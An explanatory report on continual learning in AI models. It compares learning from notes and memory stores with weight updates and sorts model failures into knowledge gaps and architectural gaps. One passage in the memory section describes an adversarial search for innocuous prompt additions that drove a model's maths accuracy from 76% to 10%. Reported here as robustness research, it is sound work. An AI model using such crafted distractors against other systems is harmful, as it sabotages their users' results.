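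Amodei responds to this kind of case by arguing that broad training eventually teaches a model to handle tasks it has never seen. He told Patel that GPT-1, which trained mostly on fiction, generalised badly, and that generalisation began when GPT-2 trained on text from across the internet. After that, a model could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, although nobody had taught it to. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks. On this view, companies build practice environments for Excel to add variety to training, not because models must learn every program separately. He also thinks it is unfair to compare pretraining with a person's education, because a brain starts with structure supplied by evolution and a language model starts with random numbers.

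This answers Patel's question about why companies train skills in advance, but it relies on history repeating itself. Amodei admitted some uncertainty about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he said models already carry skills over from checkable tasks to others. Greenblatt is less hopeful about efficiency but thinks developers can get around the problem with more computing power, more data and many practice environments. He estimates that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10²³ calculations and that the largest training runs would soon reach 10²⁷, or roughly 3,300 lifetimes. He says models that learned as efficiently as the best people for the same computation would be vastly superhuman almost at once. He concludes that matching people would have to take more computation per lesson, or that developers can't yet do it at all.

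Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, doesn't think scaling will close the gap. According to Patel's summary on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Sutton thinks language models can't learn on the job, and that doing so requires a new architecture with no separate training phase, which will make them obsolete. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he sees language models as about a quarter of intelligence. He and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, on this idea, so they have a commercial interest in it.

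The most detailed version of this view is a plan for a different kind of learner by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026). *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* starts from the observation that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once released. Human experts do the learning for them, by collecting data and choosing the training steps. The result is domain mismatch, where the data a system meets in use differ from its training data. A larger training set can't fix this, because real life always produces unseen cases and keeps changing. "Essentially nothing" is a fair description of a model's weights, but it ignores what the model picks up within a session, which Amodei counts as real learning.

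Dupoux and colleagues distinguish learning by observation, which they call System A, from learning by action, System B. Pretraining on text is an example of System A. It scales well, but a learner that only watches can't choose the data it needs and struggles to tell causes from coincidences. Reinforcement learning belongs to System B. The learner looks for a way of acting, π, that makes its expected total reward as large as possible:

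J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in situation s at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This kind of learning can discover new solutions, but it needs a great many attempts and a well-defined r. Greenblatt's worry about self-checking and Toner's about unscored work both concern where r would come from in an ordinary job.

In children and animals, learning by watching and learning by acting help each other. Watching gives a learner a compact picture of the world and a way to predict what an action will do, so it needs fewer attempts. Acting lets the learner look for informative data. Language models go through both kinds of learning, but in a fixed order that engineers choose. Dupoux and colleagues propose adding a controller, System M, which would track the system's own uncertainty and prediction errors and decide when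 to watch, when to act and when to review stored memories. They want to fix its rules in advance, as evolution did for animals. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* (2026) describes the method as optimising the controller over millions of simulated lifetimes, which would take enormous computing power.

Dupoux and colleagues call this a blueprint, and they haven't built it. Much of their case for the controller comes from studies of infants and animals. These studies are good evidence that brains control their own learning, but weaker evidence that machines must do it the same way. Lambert's supporters could again point out that aeroplanes don't fly the way birds do.

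### Where the camps differ

People in this debate disagree about how much of a job can be put into text, though few deny that released models learn poorly on the job. Lambert's and Amodei's arguments depend on the answer being nearly all of it, at least for the jobs that matter most. The examples of Patel's editors and Toner's colleague in the finance office suggest that a lot gets left out. None of these writers cites a direct test, which would give an agent all of an office's files, messages and recorded calls and compare its work with that of an employee hired six months earlier.

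They also disagree about whether slow learning is only a difference of degree. Greenblatt and Amodei think it is, so they expect more computing power, better methods and broader training to reduce it or make up for it. Sutton, like Dupoux and colleagues, thinks a system has to be designed to learn from the start. If Amodei is right, models that have practised a wider range of tasks should need fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar one. If they still need about as many, his comparison with GPT-2 fails.

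The widest gap in dates comes from a disagreement about what happens first. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people, and Kokotajlo's date of 2028 depends on a similar sequence. Patel thinks AI would need to learn like a person before it could do that research.

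## Which AI failures could experience fix, and which could it not?

An assistant would probably learn a lot about grants from a year in Toner's finance office. It is less clear that a year of looking at line drawings would teach it to notice where the lines cross. Learning on the job would even out an AI system's abilities only if experience could fix most of its weak spots, as it probably could with grants.

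A knowledge gap is a failure that disappears once the system has the facts, examples or feedback that the job supplies. An architectural gap remains after this experience because it comes from how the system takes in information, computes or learns. The name is a little misleading, since a poor training method can cause such a gap even when the network's design is fine.

Both definitions classify a failure by what removes it, so a wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell which kind it is. The classification also depends on the learner. If a system needs a thousand examples to learn a skill and the job supplies fifty, experience on the job won't fix the failure, but a system with a better learning method might learn the skill from those fifty.

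### A test in five steps

Some failures are bad luck, so it makes sense to ask each question several times before looking for a cause. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 235 questions that are easy for people but hard for AI models, and gave each model four attempts at every question with a text answer. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was right on 73.8% of its attempts at the text-only questions, but it answered 84.3% of those questions correctly at least once. Some of its failures were therefore on questions it could sometimes answer.

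For failures that keep coming back, the following steps run roughly from cheap to expensive.

1. **Supply the missing fact.** Put it in the context and ask again. If the answer is now right, and stays right on other questions that need the same fact, the model lacked only information.
2. **Supply worked examples.** Show the model several solved cases. If this works when a plain statement didn't, the model already had the skill and needed to find out what people wanted from it.
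3. **Fine-tune on the failing task.** If this works, the network can hold the skill and its earlier training hadn't put it there. If it doesn't, the fault may be in the network or in the training method, or the training may have been too short. Some systems for the ARC-AGI puzzles go as far as training on each puzzle.
4. **Test longer or altered versions.** A model that does well on the trained cases and badly on slightly different ones has learned something narrower than the skill.
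5. **Change the input encoding, the tools or the reasoning steps.** If one of these changes removes a failure that more practice left in place, the cause was in how the system took in the problem or worked on it.

Anyone with a chatbot can do the first two steps, but fine-tuning needs access to the weights. If the system succeeds with a tool, it may only have worked around a weakness the model still has.

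### What an office never writes down

Suppose an assistant in Toner's finance office sends a request through the wrong website because the official guidance is out of date. Once someone tells it which website to use, it sends the next request to the right place. The assistant only lacked a piece of information, so a single correction fixes the failure.

Other preferences are harder to state. A manager may know a good funding request when she sees one but be unable to say what makes it good. Examples should help here, such as ten requests she approved and ten she sent back. Step four would then test the assistant on a request for an unfamiliar kind of grant, to check whether it had learned her preferences or only the surface features of those twenty documents.

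The job requires more than information. Toner says her colleague has to build relationships with the people who grant exceptions, so that they will help her.

Toner is describing a real job, not an experiment, so this sorting is a judgement about what would probably happen. It fits Infinite Faculty's observation that large pretrained models can often learn a new task well in context, although the gap returns after the session unless the system saves what the model learned.

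### Counting letters

Language models read text as tokens, which are often chunks of several letters. Suppose a model receives "strawberry" as "straw" and "berry". Each chunk reaches the network as a code number, say 4,310 and 877, and nothing in those numbers shows how the chunk is spelled, whereas a child can see the letters on the page. To count the letter r, the model must have learned from other text that "straw" contains one and "berry" contains two, and must then add them up.

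Telling the model that the answer is three corrects its answer for only one word. Spelling the word out with spaces between the letters helps more generally, because each letter then usually gets its own token. If the model then counts correctly, the original chunks caused the error. If it still miscounts, it also has a problem with counting.

Letter-counting errors come from a model's design, which takes in text as chunks rather than single letters. Enough training could in principle make up for this without changing the encoding, because the vocabulary of chunks is limited and a model could learn how each one is spelled. One user's corrections would do this very slowly, since a correction about "strawberry" wouldn't teach the model how most other chunks are spelled.

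Santelmo and colleagues include a related group of tasks, such as writing a string of an exact length. They think reading text in chunks may partly explain why these tasks are hard, but they didn't change the encoding to check. DeepSeek-V4 did well on this group even though it reads text in chunks, as nearly all language models do, so the encoding doesn't make such tasks impossible.

A short program can count letters perfectly, so letter counting is an obvious case for a tool. But Santelmo and colleagues found that tools sometimes lowered accuracy across their benchmark as a whole. A model has to recognise that a question needs the tool and then use it properly.

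### Lines that cross

The line-crossing failure that Toner mentions comes from *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on simple visual tasks. In one task, four leading models looked at 1,800 pictures of two bent lines and counted whether the lines crossed zero, one or two times. GPT-4o got 41.6% right, Claude 3 Sonnet 43.4%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 66.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75.4%. Random guessing would score 33.3%, and the researchers expected people to score 100%.

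Missing knowledge doesn't explain these failures. The models were no more accurate when given two worked examples, asked to reason step by step, or asked to improve the prompt first. Models that "think" for longer before answering were no better. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 72.8% over the seven visual tasks, and its slow-thinking version averaged 71.6%. Models did much better on most of the tasks when the shapes were further apart, so they had understood the questions.

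A vision-language model has an image part, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a language part, which uses those numbers to write the answer. To find out which part was failing, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues froze the image parts of two small open models and trained a very simple classifier to count crossings from the image part's numbers alone, using 4,410 pictures for training and another 945 for testing. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time. The complete models got 33% and 38% on the same kind of task, about as good as guessing. The information was reaching the language part, which couldn't turn it into an answer.

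This suggests that fine-tuning the language part could help. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues didn't try it on crossing lines, but in a later study of diagram reading, *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), training only the language part improved accuracy on every type of question. Training the image part as well improved accuracy further on one group of questions, probably because the image part hadn't been picking up enough for those questions.

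*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes a task in which a model counts objects by colour in a scene shown from two viewpoints. Fine-tuning the language part raised exact accuracy from 3.0% to 68.6%. A simple classifier using the image part's output got 65.0%, so fine-tuning seems to have recovered most of the information the image part could supply. People got 93.3%. The remaining gap of about 25 points may come from detail that the image part loses, in which case further training of the language part would not close it.

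The fine-tuned model also scored 66.8% on pictures with added axes, which it hadn't been fine-tuned on, but its new skill carried over only partly to related tasks. Other studies of simple visual tasks report the same weakness at step four.

- In *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025), fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on simple perception puzzles raised its score by more than 60 points, but the model couldn't fully apply what it had learned to tasks that need similar skills.
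- In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026), the same model practised tasks with blocks and showed no trace of generalisation to closely related ones. A newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, did somewhat better.

Step five has helped less with pictures than with letters. *Are VLMs Really Blind* (2024) had models describe a picture in words before answering. This improved results on simple geometry overall, but the gain on counting wasn't statistically significant. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-32B tools for marking and cropping pictures while counting objects. The model got 32.2% right without tools, 33.6% with all of them, and 25.2% with cropping alone. Marking objects helps a child count only because the child can already tell where one object ends and the next begins.

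These are small open models. The best commercial ones do better but still struggle with crowded pictures. In one set of results in *Give the Model a Finger*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact accuracy was 75% for pictures with the fewest objects and 20% for those with the most. Santelmo and colleagues found that no model they tested scored above 60% on counting objects in images. Neither result is for crossing lines, so the 2024 scores may not describe today's models.

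Whether experience could fix a model's failure to count line crossings probably depends on how the model learns. Adding facts and examples to the context doesn't close the gap, but the part of the model that processes images supplies the information the task needs, and training on similar pictures has closed much of the gap in related tasks. A model that could update its own weights would therefore have a fair chance of learning to count crossings, while one that could only keep notes probably wouldn't.

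### Multiplying long numbers

Researchers have studied the multiplication failure more thoroughly than the other three, partly because a program can produce as many exercises as they want. The difficulty here is giving the product without writing down any steps.

Number the digits of each factor from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the last digits. The digit at position k of the product comes from these calculations:

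sₖ = sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10, and rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

Here r is the carry and ĉ is the running sum. For 12 × 34, position 0 gives 2 × 4 = 8. Position 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. Position 2 gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the product is 408. In longer multiplications, the middle digits are the hardest to compute. With two four-digit numbers, the digit at position 3 needs four products, plus a carry that depends on six more.

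*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested the models of early 2023 on multiplication. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit problems right, and GPT-4 got 59%. Worked examples in the prompt barely helped. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million questions and answers, which included nearly every problem up to three digits by three and four digits by two, apart from those held back for testing.

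GPT-3 became almost perfect on held-back problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. The researchers spent $50,000 on extra training to see whether it would suddenly learn the general method, as small networks sometimes do. Its results on larger problems didn't improve.

They also trained GPT-3 to write out every step of long multiplication. Again, it was nearly perfect on the sizes it had practised and failed on larger ones. Its written steps weren't always the real source of its answers. It got some four-digit by two-digit problems right, though that size was missing from that round of training, and 82.3% of those correct answers had at least one mistake in the working.

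Giving each digit its own token was not enough to fix multiplication. Dziri and colleagues tested whether the chunks were to blame, as with letters, by training another model, GPT-2 XL, from scratch on 90 million examples encoded this way. It couldn't do even three-digit by three-digit problems.

Dziri and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is that a model can find shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits, so a model can get both digits right without learning to multiply.

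The other explanation is that errors accumulate. If a model makes a mistake in each step with probability ε, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting n steps right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, a model multiplying two four-digit numbers would get all 16 one-digit products right 85% of the time. Two ten-digit numbers require 100 products, and the chance falls to 37%. This explanation assumes that the model never checks its work, and it can't account for failures on problem sizes the model has practised a lot.

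In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 80,800 four-digit by four-digit multiplication problems. After 13 passes through the data, it got about 81% of the individual digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers, and these results had not changed after 60 passes. A network with 12 layers instead of 2 did no better.

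The small network quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, and later the third from the end. It never learned the four in between. The researchers describe it as stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to its weights would improve its predictions, although a very different set of weights would. This fits the shortcuts that Dziri and colleagues found.

Bai and colleagues then made the same small network succeed in two ways. In one, the training examples included the written steps of the calculation, and the researchers removed a few more steps with each pass until only the question and answer were left. The network then got 100% right without written steps. They found that it computed products of digit pairs early on, stored them, and looked them up when needed.

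In the other, they left out the written steps and added a second training target. At each position of the answer, the network also had to predict the running sum ĉₖ:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (average squared error in the running sum)

λ sets the weight of the extra target. With that target, the network got 99% right. The ordinary loss identifies only which digit was wrong, and the extra target adds which quantity the network should have been calculating.

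So a transformer of this size can multiply four-digit numbers without written steps, but 80,800 questions with correct answers aren't enough to teach it. By the definition above, this is an architectural gap, and it comes from how the network learns. The result doesn't reach step four, because the network did nothing except multiply and Bai and colleagues didn't test it on longer numbers. They mention an earlier model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95% after ordinary fine-tuning, so standard training doesn't always fail this badly.

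Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, changed both the input and the network. He wrote numbers in binary and laid out the products of all pairs of digits on a grid. A tiny network with 321 parameters then repeatedly updated each cell from its neighbours until nothing changed. Trained on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, it multiplied correctly at every length he tested, up to 4,096 digits. A transformer with the same grid and training learned to predict a single update perfectly but failed completely on longer numbers. Wei's explanation is that a transformer's attention over the cells depends on the size of the grid, so what it had learned on small grids became noise on larger ones.

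Wei concludes that the difficulty comes from the combination of network and layout, not from multiplication itself. The experiment shows that a trained network can learn a rule that works at any length, though he tested only 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths. He also gave the network a lot of help by putting the digit products in the grid and including the correct next state for every stage in the training data. Office workers don't give feedback that detailed, and a network built for this grid can't do tasks such as writing an email.

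### Gaps that more examples would close, and tools that cover them

Experience could in principle fix some failures, but only with more examples than any job supplies. Suppose an assistant meets 20 cases of a task each working day, or about 5,000 a year. It would take 16 years to match the 80,800 problems that Bai and colleagues used, and 360 years to match the 1.8 million from *Faith and Fate*. Matching the 4,410 line drawings that trained the simple classifier would take less than a year, but a classifier learning one narrow task isn't the same as a whole model learning it.

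Developers can avoid this wait with multiplication and line drawings, because a program can generate and mark the exercises, but they can't do that for the preferences of one finance office. Learning on the job is therefore most useful where examples are rare, so it has to work with far fewer of them than the experiments above used.

Training with intermediate steps may partly solve this problem. An experienced colleague often explains how to do something as well as saying whether the result was right, and Bai and colleagues found that a model learned multiplication with this kind of information but not without it. But the researchers chose the steps and decided when to remove them, and a system learning at work would have to do both itself.

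Tools create a different kind of mixed case. A model with a calculator can multiply correctly, and Bai and colleagues suspect that some commercial models that get long multiplications right are using one. That may be all an employer needs. The weakness still shows when the tool is unavailable, or when the model has to notice in the middle of other reasoning that a product looks wrong. Judging crossing lines has no equally simple tool, because the model would still have to see where in the picture to point it.

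### How common is each kind?

Published evidence doesn't allow a reliable estimate of how many failures are knowledge gaps and how many are architectural. *Blind-Spots-Bench* sorts its questions by type, and spatial reasoning was the most frequent, coming up 53 times. But these counts depend on which failures students thought of. In October 2025, students on a graduate AI course were asked for problems that were easy for people and that leading chatbots got wrong, and the researchers then removed questions that models solved easily. Students are more likely to think of a question about a five-legged dog than one about an out-of-date website at a university where they don't work.

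The benchmark also doesn't test whether experience would fix a failure. Santelmo and colleagues gave the models no worked examples and didn't fine-tune them on the failing tasks, so a wrong answer could come from a knowledge gap or an architectural limit.

The studies that do include fine-tuning have the opposite limitation. Each examines one task or a small family of tasks that researchers picked because models were known to be bad at them. Their combined results would give no information about the failures an employer runs into during an ordinary week.

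A usable estimate would need a random sample of failures from real work, each put through all five steps. About 200 failures would be enough to estimate the share that are knowledge gaps to within roughly 7 percentage points. The researchers would also have to decide how many examples a job can be assumed to supply. With a limit of 100 examples, the crossing-lines failure would probably count as an architectural gap, but with a limit of 5,000 it might well count as a knowledge gap.

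## Do frozen models improve when they are given memory and feedback?

A system that keeps notes can store facts its model never learned, without any change to the weights. In most experiments from 2025 and 2026, this closed at least some knowledge gaps. The gains were largest on work that depends on local rules and when someone told the system what it should have done. They were smaller when the feedback was vague, and in one driving simulation memory usually made the results worse.

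### How an agent learns from its own work

Suppose an agent has to split a household bill among a user's roommates, with access to the user's phone and payment apps.

1. The agent acts. To work out who the roommates are, it searches old payments for words such as "rent" and "utilities", and it picks the wrong people.
2. It receives feedback. This may be only a failed test, or it may include the correct solution.
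3. The harness gives the model the record of the attempt and the feedback, and asks for a lesson. The model writes that it should look for roommates in the phone's contacts, where each person has a relationship label.
4. The harness saves the lesson outside the model, often with a title or a question that will help a later search find it.
5. When a similar task comes up, the agent searches the store, or the harness adds the lesson to the context automatically. The model reads it along with the new task and checks the contacts first.

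Each step can go wrong, and the third is especially hard when the feedback is just "failed", because the model has to guess which of its many actions caused the failure.

### An edited playbook and an evolving prompt

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the roommate mistake as an example in the instructions for its system, ACE. ACE keeps lessons in a playbook, a long list of short entries that the model reads before each task. The model plays three roles. As the Generator, it attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it. As the Reflector, it compares the attempt with the feedback and works out a lesson. As the Curator, it writes the lesson up as a new entry. Ordinary code then adds the entry to the list, counts how often each entry has helped or done harm, and removes near-duplicates.

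The model never rewrites the whole playbook, because rewriting can destroy it. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen with Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model rewrites all its notes after every task. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes.

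On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, ACE raised the average score of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4 to 59.4 after practice on training tasks. The score was almost as high, at 57.2, when the Reflector was not given the correct solutions, because running the code showed the agent whether something had failed. Labelling items in financial reports gives no such signal. When ACE learned while doing that task without the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

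In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) evolve a system's instructions. The method starts with a simple prompt and runs the system on a small batch of training tasks. A model reads the record of the run, the scores and any written feedback, then proposes a better prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to a pool of candidates and tests it on a larger set. It then picks a candidate to revise next, favouring those with the best score on many individual tasks. A prompt that is mediocre on average can therefore remain a candidate for revision if it is unusually good at a few tasks.

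One of GEPA's prompts is for questions that need two searches. Under this prompt, if the first search finds the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, the second search should look for the region. With the full prompt, GPT-4.1 Mini's score on these questions rose from 38% to 69%.

Stored lessons can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a prompt that GEPA wrote for AppWorld. It includes the good advice about finding roommates in the contacts, but it also instructs the agent to describe its payment requests as "I paid for cable bill". That description was presumably right for the task the lesson came from, but it would be wrong for an electricity bill. GEPA judges a prompt by its overall score, so a bad instruction can remain in a prompt that scores well.

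The gains from GEPA were uneven. The small model Qwen3 8B improved by 20 points on the two-search questions but by only about 3 on one set of maths problems and less than 2 on a test of following precise instructions. This fits the idea that notes mostly close knowledge gaps, since a prompt can explain how a search works more easily than it can make a small model good at maths. The pattern isn't strict, because GPT-4.1 Mini gained 10 points on a set of competition maths problems.

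GEPA is also some way from learning on the job. A developer supplies the training tasks and a way to score them, runs the process, and then uses the finished prompt. (Agrawal and colleagues also compare GEPA with reinforcement learning that changes the weights, and GEPA did better on five of six tasks.)

### A bank assistant that learns from corrections

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) is the closest test of learning at work. The three researchers tested Spark, a memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have released their data and test software.

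The study uses 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. Another language model plays the customer, with a goal that the agent can't see. The agent must find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents, and it succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. Leading models succeed about 25% of the time. Even when researchers put the relevant documents in the prompt, the best models reach only about 40%.

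Tablan and colleagues compared three conditions.

- In the baseline, the agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing from one conversation to the next.
- With the success signal, the agent learned after each conversation whether the outcome was right or wrong. If it was wrong, the agent could record only what to avoid, because it didn't know the right answer.
- With verified corrections, the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

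In both memory conditions, the store started empty, and the agent wrote to it only after a conversation ended. Each lesson was a rule, such as "when the customer wants this and insists on that, then do the following". During later conversations, the agent had to search the store itself. It attempted each of the 97 tasks four times, and tried all of them once before repeating any.

| Model | Condition | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once (of 97) |
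|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | No memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Success signal | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Verified corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verified corrections | 39.7% | 62 |

The improvement built up over the four rounds. Mistral Large, an open-weight model, went from solving 9 tasks in the first round to 23 in the last with corrections, and from 5 to 14 with the success signal. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model from Anthropic, went from 26 to 48 with corrections. Tablan and colleagues didn't run Sonnet with the success signal, to save money.

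Mistral Large solved more new tasks when its feedback was corrections, but it repeated its successes more reliably when its feedback was a success signal. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections and 5 with the success signal. Once it had solved a task, it solved it again in the next round 88% of the time with the success signal and 65% of the time with corrections. One likely reason is that an agent with only a success signal must find the solution by itself, so the tasks it solves are ones it can already manage.

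Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger model, gained more from corrections in percentage points than Mistral Large. Its success rate rose by 14.9 points and Mistral's by 10.6, so the gap between them grew from about 18 points to about 23. Sonnet also solved 28 of the 57 tasks it had failed without memory, about half, while Mistral solved about a quarter of the tasks it had failed. Mistral's gain was larger as a ratio, with its success rate multiplied by 2.6 and Sonnet's by 1.6, mainly because Mistral started near zero.

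Every task came up four times, so the store might have just held the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, so the agent had to recognise when a rule applied. They also gave each model the other's finished notes, and both did better than they had without memory. But they didn't test the agent on new kinds of task, and one of their results suggests that the lessons didn't help much on other tasks. By the end of the first round, the store held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet first-round success was about the same as with no memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, where each task depends on its own rule. A new bank clerk would probably have learned something general from the first 90 customers, such as which documents to check first.

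Even with corrections, Mistral Large never solved 65 of the tasks and Sonnet never solved 35. The agent may have failed to find the right rule, or found it and failed to carry it out. Real feedback would be less helpful than this study's corrections, which were always right and on time. Tablan and colleagues also ran each condition only once.

### What happens when memory is switched off

Two other studies that compared agents with and without memory also found gains. In *Darwinian Memory* (2026), the success rate of an agent that operates apps on a screen rose over five rounds with memory and stagnated without it. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) covers a narrower skill, predicting an agent's next action so that the software can run faster. On household tasks from the ALFWorld benchmark, predictions were right about 40% of the time with memory and 16% without. The benefit was smaller on tasks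 with less repetition.

Such a control can show that adding memory helped, but not whether the lessons were responsible. *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026) examined this in a driving simulator, where GPT-4o mini chose an action, such as slowing down, once a second. Two memory systems each collected experience from eight practice drives and then stopped learning. One stored past scenes as text, and the other stored them as small graphs of vehicles and lanes. On 100 new merges, the model avoided a collision 51% of the time without memory, 67% with one memory system and 66% with the other.

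Jia and Li then repeated the test with nine more sets of practice drives, and the first set turned out to be the luckiest. Each memory system beat the memory-free model with only one of the ten sets and did clearly worse with five. On average, memory lowered the collision-free rate by about 20 points. Irrelevant text of the same length did better than the memories had even with the first set, reaching 80% in its best version. A short instruction to drive cautiously reached 98%, as did a script with no language model that always slowed down. Most of the apparent learning was a change in how cautiously the model drove.

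Jia and Li tested one small, older model in one simulator, using their own versions of the published memory systems. Their result is mainly useful as a warning about how to test memory. Tablan and colleagues had no condition with irrelevant text, but two of their findings make the same explanation unlikely. Unrelated lessons in the store did not improve first-round success, and corrections outperformed the success signal by 6.7 points even though the agent used the same memory tools in both conditions.

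### What notes leave out

Jia and Li also built a driving test of something closer to tacit skill, in which the right action depended on what had happened a few moments earlier. A short script could solve the test, but none of their memory designs handled any of the 20 hazards. After one set of practice drives, the model with text memory crashed at every hazard, and after another it hesitated until time ran out. Its notes made it bolder or more timid but didn't teach it to judge the situation. Patel describes much the same problem with teaching the saxophone through written notes.

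Notes can also lose the reasons behind a decision. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana, who found that compressing an agent's context lost 60% of its facts and silently dropped rules about how it should behave. In their own system, Tablan and colleagues worried more about invented reasons, so if nothing in the conversation supported an explanation, the agent had to record the rule with a stock phrase saying the reason wasn't documented. That keeps false explanations out of the store, but an agent that doesn't know why a rule exists can't easily tell when to make an exception. Tablan and colleagues think agents sometimes apply rules to situations that only look similar. Claude Sonnet 5 solved one task in three of four attempts without memory and in none with its own corrected notes, though for a single task that could be chance.

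A third weakness is retrieval. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports that missing or poorly matched examples can make an agent worse at new tasks, and that agents learned from their own failures in some environments but not others. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) reports that agents also tend to copy whatever worked before, so a small change in the situation can lead to errors. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for additions to a prompt that would make a model fail. True, harmless remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition maths from 76% to 10%. The model ended most answers by copying the placeholder from its formatting instructions instead of filling in its answer. An ordinary memory wouldn't do this much harm, because here a program was searching for the worst text it could find, but retrieving irrelevant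 notes does carry some risk.

The memory store also grows. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes how free-text memories become stale, repetitive or inconsistent, and how hard a large collection is to check. Longer notes also give the model more to read. ACE read about 366,000 tokens per AppWorld task with its playbook and 172,000 without one. The added expense is smaller than these figures suggest because the provider can reuse stored calculations for unchanged text, and in one test this covered 92% of the input. Zhang and colleagues also found that limiting the playbook to 10,000 tokens instead of 100,000 made almost no difference on the financial labelling task. Size alone is therefore probably manageable, but staleness is harder to deal with because someone has to notice that a rule has changed.

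### Do better models use notes better?

People who expect notes to be enough sometimes call the approach prosaic continual learning, because it needs no breakthrough. An agent keeps a short list of information it always needs and writes longer documents to look up when necessary. When the developer releases a better model, the new model takes over the notes, corrects them and shortens them. On this view, memory has disappointed so far because good notes are hard to write. The model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack and state it briefly.

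Developers could train models directly to write and use notes. After a task, the model would write notes, and a new session would use them on both similar and unrelated tasks. The score would depend on how well the new session did, with a penalty for long notes. Including unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore its notes.

A context window might also have enough room for an agent's notes. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the agent needs half of them for its work. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it moves most of the detail into documents and adds only 1,000 tokens a day to the window, the space lasts 500 days, and by then a newer model would probably have replaced the current one.

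The experiments give this view some support. Besides Sonnet's larger gain in points, Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it read Sonnet's notes and in 17.0% when it learned from its own corrections. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on financial labelling, the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, gained 2.4 points from practice with the correct answers, while three others gained between 7.2 and 7.6.

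Among those three, however, the stronger models didn't gain noticeably more. GPT-5.1 improved by 7.5 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 7.6. Replacing DeepSeek with GPT-5.1 as the Reflector, which works out the lessons, added only 0.2 points. At least on a task like labelling, a model may need to be good enough to learn from its mistakes but benefit little from being stronger than that.

The exchange of notes between Mistral and Sonnet also suggests that strong models may not be much better than weaker ones at following notes. Tablan and colleagues looked at tasks that a model had never solved alone but for which the other model's notes came from at least one success. With those notes, both models succeeded in a little under a third of their attempts. The comparison is rough because there were 49 such tasks for Mistral and only 7 for Sonnet. But it suggests that Sonnet's notes helped Mistral so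 much simply because Sonnet had solved more tasks and so had more working rules to pass on.

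## What happens when experience is written into a model's weights?

Jia and Li's driving tests suggest that some skills never get written into notes. A developer can try to teach the model those skills by training it on its experience, so that the next session starts from better weights. But a network uses many of the same weights for everything it does, so a change that helps with one task can ruin its performance on another.

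### Forgetting in a model with two weights

A model with only two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. The model has learned this task with weights (1, 1), which give 1 + 1 = 2. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. The model answers 1, so its developer trains it on task B.

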